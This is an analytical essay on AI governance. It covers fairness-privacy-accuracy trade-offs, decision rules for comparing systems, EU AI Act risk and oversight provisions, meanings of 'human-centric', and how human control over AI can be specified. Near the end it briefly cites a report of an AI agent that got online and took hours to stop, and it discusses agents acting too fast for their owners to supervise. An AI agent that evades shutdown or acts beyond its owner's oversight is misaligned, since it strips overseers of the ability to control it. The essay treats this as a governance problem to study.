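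Binkyte and colleagues argue that causal knowledge can reduce the conflicts accuracy has with fairness, robustness and explainability, and can reduce the amount of noise that privacy requires. They accept that some tensions will remain. Stronger privacy often makes a model less useful whatever its causal structure, and people may consider it unfair to use a characteristic even if it has a causal effect on the outcome.

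The simulation supports this less strongly than its results suggest. The causal model received the true causal graph, which nobody has in a real hospital. Its explainability score was perfect by definition, because the score measured reliance on the two features it used. The fairness score measured how much predictions changed with insurance type, and a model that never receives insurance type cannot respond to it. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, including that fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so one change improved both.

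The accuracy comparison was also uneven, because the causal model received the hospital's identity while the other methods had only a noisy indication of it. Insurance affected the outcome in the simulation, so with enough data, a model that had insurance as well as the causal model's two features should predict at least as well as the causal model. Giving the methods different information hides the conflict between fairness and accuracy, so the simulation does not show that causal knowledge removes it.

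The account also fits some of the earlier experiments better than others. Binkyte and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues' work as a case of overfitting to spurious signals, but the weak features in that work's simple model really do predict the class, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains even with unlimited data. The class causes every feature in that model, so a causal graph would not separate the strong feature from the weak ones. To separate them, the developer needs to know which features an attacker can change.

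Invariance explains the conflict between privacy and fairness well, but causal knowledge does little to resolve it. If a group has only a few records, a model that barely responds to any one of them will also learn little about the group. Collecting more handwritten 8s would improve results on them more than drawing a causal graph would.

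## How conflicts between attributes can be settled

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a privacy-preserving model loses on small groups, but a hospital cannot decide from that figure alone whether the privacy is worth the loss. NIST says more generally that analysis can reveal that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the right response depends on the values at stake. NIST also says organisations should choose their response openly and be able to justify it, but does not describe a procedure for making that choice.

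### What the official texts require

In guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019, an expert group used predictive policing as an example of a conflict between attributes. It may reduce crime, but it can involve surveillance that limits people's liberty and privacy. The group wanted developers to settle such conflicts by reasoned reflection on the evidence, not by intuition, and to document their choices. *Building trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says that trade-offs between the guidelines' seven requirements should be "rationalised and accounted for".

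The group exempted some rights from balancing. No amount of crime prevention, for instance, can justify a system that violates human dignity. The exemption survived even though, as Klöver and Fanta reported, industry members had the term "red lines" removed. It constrains developers less than a list of forbidden uses would, because people can disagree about what violates dignity. An applicant might feel degraded by a rejection that nobody can explain, for example, while the vendor could argue that it was an ordinary rejection.

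Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, complain that the guidelines offer no worked solutions. They also warn that without a stated level of safety, companies have a reason to play down risks and meet "their own minimal standards". They want developers to tell the public how they resolved each conflict, and think this would cost companies little.

The AI Act treats these conflicts as a question of risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to consider how the Act's requirements interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable", though this requirement does not specify by whom. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand, which makes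 it harder to pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

The AI Act leaves unclear how much a provider must spend on reducing risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal called for reducing risks "as far as possible" through design. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this approach unworkable and argued for a reasonableness test and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final text says "as far as technically feasible", and Parliament tried and failed to add an explicit reasonableness test to the rule on acceptable risk. Lawyers still disagree about whether providers may weigh costs. If they may, a provider can skip a repair that costs €2 million and would prevent €1 million of harm. Otherwise, it must make any repair that is technically feasible. EU medical device law expressly provides for weighing risks against the benefit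 to patients, but Article 9 of the AI Act contains no such clause.

*AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An auditor can therefore check whether a provider has criteria and has followed them, but the standard contains no figure to compare them with. An optional annex deals with criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

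### Four decision rules

Suppose an employer has to choose between two hiring systems, each with a score from 0 to 1 on four attributes.

| | Reliability | Safety | Security | Fairness | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| System B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Neither system beats the other on everything, so the choice depends on how the employer combines the scores.

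A **weighted sum** multiplies each attribute's score by a weight that reflects the attribute's importance, then adds the results. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights give the plain average, and A wins.

**Minimum thresholds** exclude any system that scores below a set level on any attribute. A threshold of 0.7 rejects A because of its fairness score. Both systems would pass at 0.5, so the employer may need another rule to choose between them. If the threshold were 0.8, both would fail and the employer may have to buy neither.

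The **weakest link** rule ranks systems by their lowest score, so it ranks B first. The other scores have no effect, so a system that scored 0.76 on all four attributes would rank above one that scored 0.75 on fairness and a perfect 1 on the other three.

**Strict priority** means ranking the attributes and comparing systems on the top one, using the next only to break a tie. A ranks higher if safety comes first, and B does if fairness comes first. A lead of 0.01 on the top attribute outweighs any loss on the others.

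The weighted sum favours A only when the weight of fairness, f, is relatively low. Let the other three attributes share the remaining 1 − f equally.

1. A's total is 0.9(1 − f) + 0.5f, which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.4f.
2. B's total is 0.75 whatever the weights are.
3. The totals are equal when 0.4f = 0.15, so f = 0.375.

At that point each of the other attributes has a weight of about 0.208, so B wins if the employer considers fairness more than 1.8 times as important as each of them.

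NIST's framework contains traces of all four rules. "Balancing" the characteristics suggests a weighted sum, and treating validity and reliability as a necessary condition suggests a threshold. The remark that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics suggests the weakest-link rule. NIST also gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. Two organisations could therefore both follow the framework in good faith, yet one could buy A and the other B.

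### Units, weights and minimum standards

A fairness score of 0.5 and a security score of 0.5 have no common unit. The fairness score might be a ratio between two groups' selection rates, while the security score might be the share of attacks that the system withstood. The measurements therefore give no reason to treat a 0.1 change in one as equal in value to a 0.1 change in the other.

Rescaling a score can change the result. Suppose an assessor rescales fairness so that the worst product on the market, at 0.4, gets 0 and the best, at 0.9, gets 1. A's fairness score becomes 0.2 and B's 0.7. With equal weights, A now averages 0.725 and B 0.738, so B wins, although neither system has changed.

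The objection applies to weighted sums and the weakest link, which both compare scores across attributes. It does not apply to thresholds if the employer sets each one in its attribute's own unit, such as "at most one harm in 10,000 tasks" and "a selection ratio of at least 0.8". Strict priority also avoids it, because it compares safety only with safety and fairness only with fairness.

Weights also make value judgements look like technical settings. A vendor that wants to sell A can choose any fairness weight below 0.375 and present the total as a calculation. But an employer who buys A without using weights has still judged that the gain in the other three attributes is worth the loss of fairness. The best remedy is to publish the tipping point and the scales, so that people can debate whether fairness deserves 1.8 times the weight of security, which they can't do if they see only a total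 of 0.80.

In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues try to make self-assessment less subjective. They represent the European requirements and their components as a network, then calculate how trust spreads through it with PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms for ranking web pages by their links. However, someone still has to decide which components to link and, for TrustRank, which starting points to trust. These decisions affect the result much as weights do, and may be harder for an outsider to notice.

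Thresholds have a different weakness. They encourage vendors to design to the minimum. B's vendor could cut its spending until every score fell to 0.70 and still pass. A threshold therefore works better alongside a duty to keep improving. Article 9 appears to contain such a duty, since its wording on reducing risks as far as technically feasible is not limited to systems that fail the acceptability test.

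A system can also pass a threshold by luck. Suppose the fairness score is the share of disabled applicants whom a tool judges correctly, and the true share is 68%. In a test on 100 such applicants, the tool would reach a threshold of 70% about 38% of the time. A vendor that ran the test three times would have about a three in four chance of passing at least once. Setting the threshold in advance prevents this only if the vendor has to report every attempt.

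### Safety cases and participation

Instead of using a single score, engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each in whatever unit suits it, so a critic can challenge a particular step. A similar document for system B could state that the employer accepts lower reliability to get fairer results, explain why, and describe how recruiters will catch the extra mistakes.

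The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, which can bias their assessment. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case therefore needs a reader who is independent of the company and can refuse approval.

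Involving the people who bear the consequences is another way to make value judgements more legitimate. NIST recommends broad and diverse input, "when properly resourced", and the European guidelines call for involving stakeholders throughout a system's life. Gasparotti and Hoffmann doubt that developers can involve everyone affected, though they think manufacturers gain from the feedback. Future job applicants are especially hard to consult about a hiring tool because nobody knows yet who they are. A disability organisation could speak for some of them, but the employer would still have to decide which organisations to invite.

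Participation gives the employer better information about what people value, but someone must also decide how to combine their answers. Suppose 100 applicants each propose a weight for fairness, with 60 choosing 0.25 and 40 choosing 0.60. Most of them prefer A, but their average weight is 0.39, which is above the tipping point, so using the average selects B.

The AI Act gives affected people information more than influence. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and users of systems that help make decisions about people, including recruitment tools, must tell those people. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess the effects on fundamental rights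 and send the results to the authorities. Article 27 requires this assessment to identify the groups likely to be affected and the complaint mechanisms, but it does not require anyone to consult those groups. Most private employers that screen applicants with AI do not have to make the assessment.

### Sensitive data and the detection of bias

An employer cannot check whether a tool treats disabled applicants fairly without knowing who is disabled. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can look for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

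Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this permission as a clash between non-discrimination and data protection law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. Legislators reasoned that users can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk class can do serious damage. Their example is a tool that scores applications for permits or licences and shuts some groups out of public services.

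For these newly included organisations, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who uses the permission must also meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls
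- no other party receives or sees the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to require only that the processing of sensitive data be "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion in January 2026, and Pingen, in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, describes the wider permission as one of their central concerns. According to Mondaq, they wanted to limit it to strictly necessary cases in which bias posed a sufficiently serious risk. Parliament and the Council restored the words "strictly necessary" (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). This makes it harder for a company to use sensitive data merely because they are the most convenient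 option.

This solution sets conditions instead of assigning weights to fairness and privacy. The first condition requires a company to establish that the conflict is real, since it may use sensitive data only if no other method would find the bias. The remaining conditions work like thresholds, and a company must meet all of them however large the gain in fairness.

The compromise still has drawbacks. Because the company cannot share the data with any other party, an outside auditor may be unable to repeat its test. Deleting the data after correcting the bias protects applicants, but the company will have to collect it again if an update brings the bias back.

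Article 4a also "does not create any obligation" for the organisations it newly covers to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty from December 2027, and the permission already applies so that they can prepare. An employer that uses the reaction game could therefore check the game's results for bias against disabled applicants today, but does not have to. Applicants can also choose not to disclose a disability. If only 20 of the 50 disabled applicants disclosed theirs, and the tool judged 12 of the 20 correctly, its true accuracy for disabled applicants could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

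### Who should decide

Article 9 and the draft standard leave most decisions about acceptable risk to the company that provides the system. The company knows the system best and can respond quickly when something changes, but Laux and colleagues object that it also wants to sell the system.

A standards committee could set common levels, but has good reasons not to. One standard has to cover systems as different as exam software and medical devices, so a single level would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Committee members are also unelected experts. They are well placed to decide how to measure a false negative rate, but have no special authority to decide how many suitable applicants a tool may reject.

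Regulators see many companies' systems and could set different levels of acceptable risk for different fields. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators to give more guidance on this for similar reasons. But regulators and courts often examine a decision after someone has been hurt, when the harm looks easier to foresee than it was. One possible remedy comes from company law, where courts in many countries avoid second-guessing directors who acted in good faith and on adequate information. A similar rule for AI would protect careful companies from unfair blame. However, directors risk the money of shareholders who chose to invest, whereas a job applicant usually has no say in the risks a vendor accepts.

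Legislatures have the best claim to settle conflicts between rights, because voters can remove legislators. The sensitive-data rule shows that legislatures can settle these conflicts in some detail, and that outside criticism can influence the result. But they cannot do this for every product, and a law that set a numerical limit for each kind of tool would soon be out of date.

A sensible division of responsibility would have legislatures decide which rights nobody may trade away, and regulators set minimum levels for each field. Committees would define the measurements, and companies would choose among the designs that pass and publish their reasons. The AI Act partly follows this pattern through its bans and its rule on sensitive data, but it largely lets providers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

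## What human-centric means

A company that must choose between fairness and security needs some idea of what its AI system is for. Governments often say that AI should be "human-centric" or "human-centred", but these terms have at least four meanings. They can mean that AI benefits people, that it respects their rights and dignity, that it stays under human control, or that its design suits its users.

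### Benefit, rights, control and design

In *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), Japan's Cabinet Office writes mainly about benefit. It hopes AI will help the country cope with an ageing population, labour shortages and rural decline. Its seven principles are based on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. One of the seven, the Human-Centric Principle, touches on all four senses: AI should expand people's abilities and help them pursue their own well-being, it must not infringe fundamental rights, people must decide for themselves how to use it, and it should be easy enough to use that everyone can benefit. The principle includes no rule for when these aims conflict.

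The Cabinet Office also calls for an "AI-Ready Society" in which everyone can learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science. That may be sensible education policy, but it stretches the meaning of "human-centric", since people would be adapting to the technology.

The OECD used "human-centred" mainly to mean respect for rights. Under its 2019 principle on "human-centred values and fairness", listed in the *Comparison of AI guidelines* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers and operators should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including dignity, privacy and labour rights. When governments revised the OECD's AI recommendation in 2024, they replaced "human-centred" in the principle's heading with the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The new heading is more definite because treaties define human rights and courts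 interpret them.

Under recital 6 of the AI Act, AI should develop in line with the EU's fundamental rights and be a human-centric technology that serves people as a tool and increases their well-being. These aims can conflict, because benefits add up across people while a right protects each person. Suppose a fraud detector saves a million taxpayers €20 each but wrongly stops the child benefit of 200 families, who lose €5,000 each. People as a whole are €19 million better off, but 200 families have lost money they had a right to.

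The European expert group used "human-centric" to mean human control in its 2019 guidelines. It wanted people and AI to divide work according to "human-centric design principles", which meant leaving people a meaningful choice and securing human oversight of the system's work. The Japanese ministry also reproduces this passage.

Product designers use "human-centred design" to mean a process for making products easier to use. ISO 9241-210, an international standard last revised in 2019, describes a process in which designers study users and their tasks, test designs with those users and revise the designs. An auditor can check whether a company followed the process, so this sense is probably the easiest to test. But a company can follow every step and still produce something people would be better off without.

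A betting app could be such a product. Its designers may have tested it with hundreds of gamblers until anyone could place a bet in two taps, and every bet may be the user's own choice. But if the app uses AI to make offers to people who have just lost heavily, the easy interface makes the app more harmful by removing the delay in which they might have decided to stop.

An implanted defibrillator benefits patients, but no doctor can overrule it in an emergency. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, often while the patient is far from a hospital. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists it with airbags among the devices that leave no time for human intervention. Doctors have some control over the device because they choose its settings beforehand, but they can't control a particular shock.

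Human control doesn't guarantee respect for rights. A police officer who uses face recognition to identify peaceful protesters may fully control the system and still violate their rights.

### Shneiderman's two axes

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on two separate axes and argues that a good design can be high on both. Engineers have often treated them as opposite ends of one scale, on which more automation always means less control. In a well-known version from 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores people.

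One of his examples is a pump that gives pain relief to hospital patients. He describes four designs.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock enforces a wait between doses | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump works out a safe dose from data about the patient and the illness |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The pump chooses the doses from sensor readings, the time of day and the patient's activity |

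The automated pump without a trigger has a serious weakness, because its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The automated pump with a trigger lets the patient judge the pain while the machine does the calculation. In Shneiderman's version, patients can also find out why the pump limits their medication, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps for faults.

Human control and automation coexist here because the patient and the pump control different things. They still conflict when both could control the same thing, such as the dose limit. If the pump enforces a ten-minute wait, the patient can get only about six doses an hour, however often they squeeze. Giving the patient more control over that limit would give the pump less, and a designer who wants to prevent overdoses has to leave the limit to the pump. The single scale therefore still describes one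 decision fairly well, but it doesn't describe a whole system well.

Shneiderman doesn't want designers to maximise both human control and automation in every case. He thinks people should keep full control of activities they want to master, such as playing the piano. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so Boeing left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so aircraft have locks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) keeps both warnings, calling them "over-automation" and "over-control".

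Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until those measures exist, a designer who places a product in the top right of the table is mostly giving an opinion.

AI agents are a hard case for the framework. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which adopts Shneiderman's axes, gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders can react, which would make their authority meaningless. An agent that edits software or books travel may be slower, but its owner has a similar problem. If it takes 1,000 actions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the review takes more than eight hours. The owner can make the agent wait for approval, which reduces automation, or have only a sample of its actions checked, which reduces control.

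One possible reply is that owners can control an agent without approving every action, by setting a spending limit, stopping the agent and reversing its mistakes. Shneiderman points out that after a flash crash, a sudden price collapse caused by high-speed trading, market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs. An owner can likewise restore an edited file from a backup, but can't take back a secret the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

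Shneiderman would leave fast tasks to machines after extensive testing and keep complex, poorly understood tasks under high human control. But an agent's work can be both too fast to supervise and too varied to test thoroughly. The pain pump shows that automation and human control can coexist, but it is weak evidence that they can coexist in an agent with a long, open-ended task.

### The Dumfries House Principles

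On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. They are named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles III met AI leaders in September. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for which wording.

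Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings in full. Five are about benefit: AI is an engine of human progress, it must serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should expand fulfilling work and education. Two are about accountability: power should be accountable, and humans must be accountable "where stakes are ultimate". The other three call for prudence with the most advanced AI, call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and extend the principles to the physical world. Dignity comes up in the heading on work, and no heading deals with ease of use.

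The principles rely on human control less than some reports suggest. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, recalls that the King urged his guests in September to keep AI under human control, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the principles require humans to always be in control. The heading mentions only accountability, and only where the stakes are highest. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) is closer to that wording, and describes humans "retaining responsibility" for the most consequential decisions. Someone can be accountable without having control, as when a manufacturer is accountable for a defibrillator's shock that nobody could have stopped.

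The text under the headings is more specific. According to Thesis9, which cites Politico, the text calls for a right to appeal to a human if AI plays a part in a decision with very serious consequences. Its examples come from education, health, security and justice, but not employment, so it is unclear whether a rejected job applicant could appeal.

The principles are not binding. Ditchley says it did not mean to prescribe a regulatory system, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies comply. It is also unclear whether the companies signed anything. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse follows the BBC in calling them signatories, while Ditchley mentions only participants who contributed. This matters because a company that signed would be easier to accuse of breaking its word. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the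 principles, but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

### Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and the Vatican published it ten days later. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers.

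The encyclical relies mainly on dignity, which the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page describes as the criterion for guiding technical progress. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, so it does not depend on their intelligence or usefulness, and no government can take it away. The Pope also invites everyone to help build "a more human and fraternal society", a goal closer to benefit, but dignity limits how anyone may pursue it. A Catholic could object to the fraud detector that wronged 200 families even if it made everyone else richer.

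The OECD's principle also includes dignity, but as one item in a list of values that governments agreed on and have already revised. The Pope's version is harder to revise or bargain away. But it depends on a religious premise that many people reject, though they may accept the conclusion for other reasons.

### Objections to the phrase

"Human-centric" does not specify which humans count when their interests differ. A hiring tool that saves recruiters time may harm applicants, and letting recruiters overrule it gives applicants no control. Some of Shneiderman's own examples involve a similar choice. A car that won't start until the driver passes a breath test takes control away from drunk drivers to protect everyone else on the road. Most people would accept that, but this requires a judgement about whose interests matter more, which the term does not provide. The Dumfries House Principles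 call for burdens to be shared fairly and, according to Thesis9, warn against building data centres without involving local communities. The warning identifies one group that could lose out, but not how much its members should have to accept.

The phrase also leaves out animals. D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, calls the principles "human-centred and environmentally conscious", as if concern for the environment were an addition. The King prefers to think of people as part of nature. But protecting the environment does not necessarily protect animals. Suppose an AI system lets a farm keep more hens in less space, with less feed and waste. Eggs become cheaper and the farm pollutes less, but the hens' lives get worse. The European expert group did better by including other living beings in one of its requirements.

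Some people think AI systems might one day have interests that matter morally. The open letter in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a public draft hosted by the University of Oxford, affirms the worth of every "natural human person" and denies that intelligence makes artificial systems people's equals. That is a reasonable answer to people who would give machines rights for being intelligent, but a weaker one to people who worry that machines might suffer, since the usual case for protecting animals also depends on suffering rather than intelligence. LaCasse quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wants to avoid the problem, as saying that developers should build AI as a tool and not as a "conscious entity". This would work only if developers could tell whether a system was conscious.

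These omissions are harder to defend in definitions that mention only benefits to people than in definitions about human control. A farmer with full control of an AI system can use it to make hens' lives better, so human control does not imply that only humans matter.

Another objection is that the phrase is too broad to rule much out. When Japan's Cabinet Office consulted on its draft, the software industry group BSA replied that it "strongly agrees" that AI should promote dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. This suggests that companies did not expect these three values to restrict them much, though industry agreement doesn't make the values empty.

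Dignity also appeals to people who disagree about what it requires. In July 2025 the general assembly of Humanists International, a worldwide body of secular groups, adopted the *Luxembourg Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*. Humanists UK, which drafted the declaration, reports in *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) that it calls for AI that accords with human rights and intrinsic dignity. The Vatican could endorse those words, but Humanists UK campaigns for legal assisted dying, which the Catholic Church regards as a violation of dignity. If a chatbot helped a terminally ill patient apply for an assisted death, Humanists UK and the Church would probably disagree about whether the chatbot was human-centric.

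The phrase does exclude some views. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should accept, and prepare for, a future in which AI succeeds them, which isn't human-centric in any of the four senses. But most companies and governments hold less radical positions, so excluding his view does little to help a regulator choose between two hiring tools.

### An aim or a test

Defenders of the phrase can reply that an aim can guide decisions without providing a test. A hospital's promise to put patients first doesn't determine a drug dose, but staff can still conclude from it that the hospital's own convenience is a poor reason to delay an operation. The Ditchley Foundation likewise offers its principles to help people "ask the right questions" when AI presents new dilemmas. An aim can also have some legal effect, because EU courts read unclear provisions in light of a law's purpose.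 The term "human-centric" in Article 1 of the AI Act could therefore influence a close case, even though a company cannot break Article 1 itself.

This reply is convincing as long as someone writes more specific rules to serve the aim. Japan's Cabinet Office asked developers and operators to do this by adopting their own principles based on its general ones. The right to appeal to a human is specific enough to check. If an AI system refuses a patient treatment, an inspector can find out whether the patient can reach someone with the power to change the decision.

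The reply is much less convincing when a vendor uses "human-centric" in an advertisement. The vendor is describing a product, so a buyer can reasonably ask which sense the vendor means and what evidence supports the claim.

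## Whether human control can be specified precisely

Human control, one of the four senses of "human-centric", is harder to check than it looks. The presence of an off switch is easy to confirm, but the person beside it may not know when to press it, or may have only a minute to read a file that needs an hour.

### Approval, monitoring and the power to switch off

"Human control" can mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as when a recruiter must confirm every rejection. It can also mean that a person watches a system that acts on its own and steps in when something looks wrong. Or it can mean authority over whether the system runs at all, as when a company's board decides to buy or drop a hiring tool.

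People can have one of these powers without the others. A recruiter who can overrule individual rejections usually can't cancel the vendor's contract, which is up to a board that doesn't see the applications. The AI Act gives some of the power to switch off a high-risk system to the organisation that uses it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, that organisation's duties include suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise.

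American politicians disagree about who should be able to switch off the most advanced models. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes one bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown and another that would leave the decision to the companies. The authority to order a shutdown may also be useless without the technical means to carry it out. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep running if any one part is lost, and the developer may not control all of them.

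### The abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, tell the user what to arrange, or both. The people overseeing the system must then have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

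Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for anomalies. A tester can plant faults and count how many the overseers find, but Article 14 does not set a minimum share that they must find.

They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. This is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness, and someone who knows about automation bias can still defer to the machine.

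The people overseeing an AI system must be able to interpret its output correctly. This is easy to test when the output has one right reading. A recruiter who used pymetrics, for example, should have known that a score of 0.5 was a cut-off and not a 50% chance of doing the job well.

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An inspector can check that the software allows this. It is harder to check whether a recruiter who overrides the tool twenty times a day will get into trouble with a manager who bought it to save time. Article 26 helps a little by requiring organisations to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

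Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state". Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot halt safely.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each catches 80% of false matches, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but up to 20% do when the same lookalikes fool both.

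### The draft standard on oversight

The AI Act's drafters left the details of human oversight to the standards committees. DIN, Germany's standards body, published its edition of CEN's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for providers and is not specific to any sector. Until a final version appears, providers can use advice such as the guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

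CEN's draft breaks oversight into parts small enough to test. One clause deals with the reaction timeframe. Suppose the software in a hospital pump sets the wrong rate for a drug, and the patient will be harmed after 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after 2 minutes, a nurse takes up to 10 minutes to arrive and 3 to understand the problem, and the pump needs 1 minute to stop. That takes at most 16 minutes, so oversight works. If the nurse first has to spend 10 minutes on another alarm, the pump may not stop in time. The draft also has a clause on overload and conflict, and another for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

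The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these requires a person to approve every decision in advance, which is realistic for systems that make thousands of decisions a day. For remote biometric identification, however, the draft has a clause on technically preventing outputs that nobody has reviewed. Retrospective review can affect only what happens after a decision, so it can get a rejected applicant a second look but comes too late to prevent an overdose.

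A separate clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness Article 14 requires. A good test needs a group that works without the tool. Suppose recruiters judge 200 applications, and the tool gives wrong advice on 20 of them. Recruiters judge 16 of those 20 correctly without advice and 9 correctly with it, so the advice has caused 7 mistakes. Without the first group, nobody could tell those mistakes from ones recruiters would have made anyway. The University of Washington experiment on biased hiring advice had a similar structure. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose without any AI recommendation in the first trial and with neutral or biased recommendations in the later trials.

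The test also has to include many cases in which the tool is right, because an overseer who rejected all advice would show no automation bias but would be useless.

The draft has functional requirements for four kinds of intervention. For a hiring tool, a tester could check them like this:

| Function | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| Disregard | The recruiter can open an application and decide on it without using the score |
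| Override | The recruiter's decision replaces the tool's, and no later step changes it back |
| Reverse | The recruiter can reinstate a rejected applicant before someone else gets the job |
| Safe state | When the tool stops, applications wait in a queue and nobody is rejected automatically |

Checks like these can expose fake control, such as an override button that has no effect on the shortlist, but they do not show that a recruiter will use a working button at the right moment.

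### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what control is for, and their answer does not depend on buttons. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that machines would kill people and nobody would be responsible. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, develop it with the help of "guidance control", an idea from the philosophy of free will and moral responsibility. They propose two necessary conditions:

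- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

A system can meet these conditions without anyone watching it. An implanted defibrillator could meet them if it gives a shock only when the patient's heart needs one and a doctor who understood the device chose its settings. Conversely, a tired operator who approves every strike a weapon proposes does not make the weapon responsive to moral reasons.

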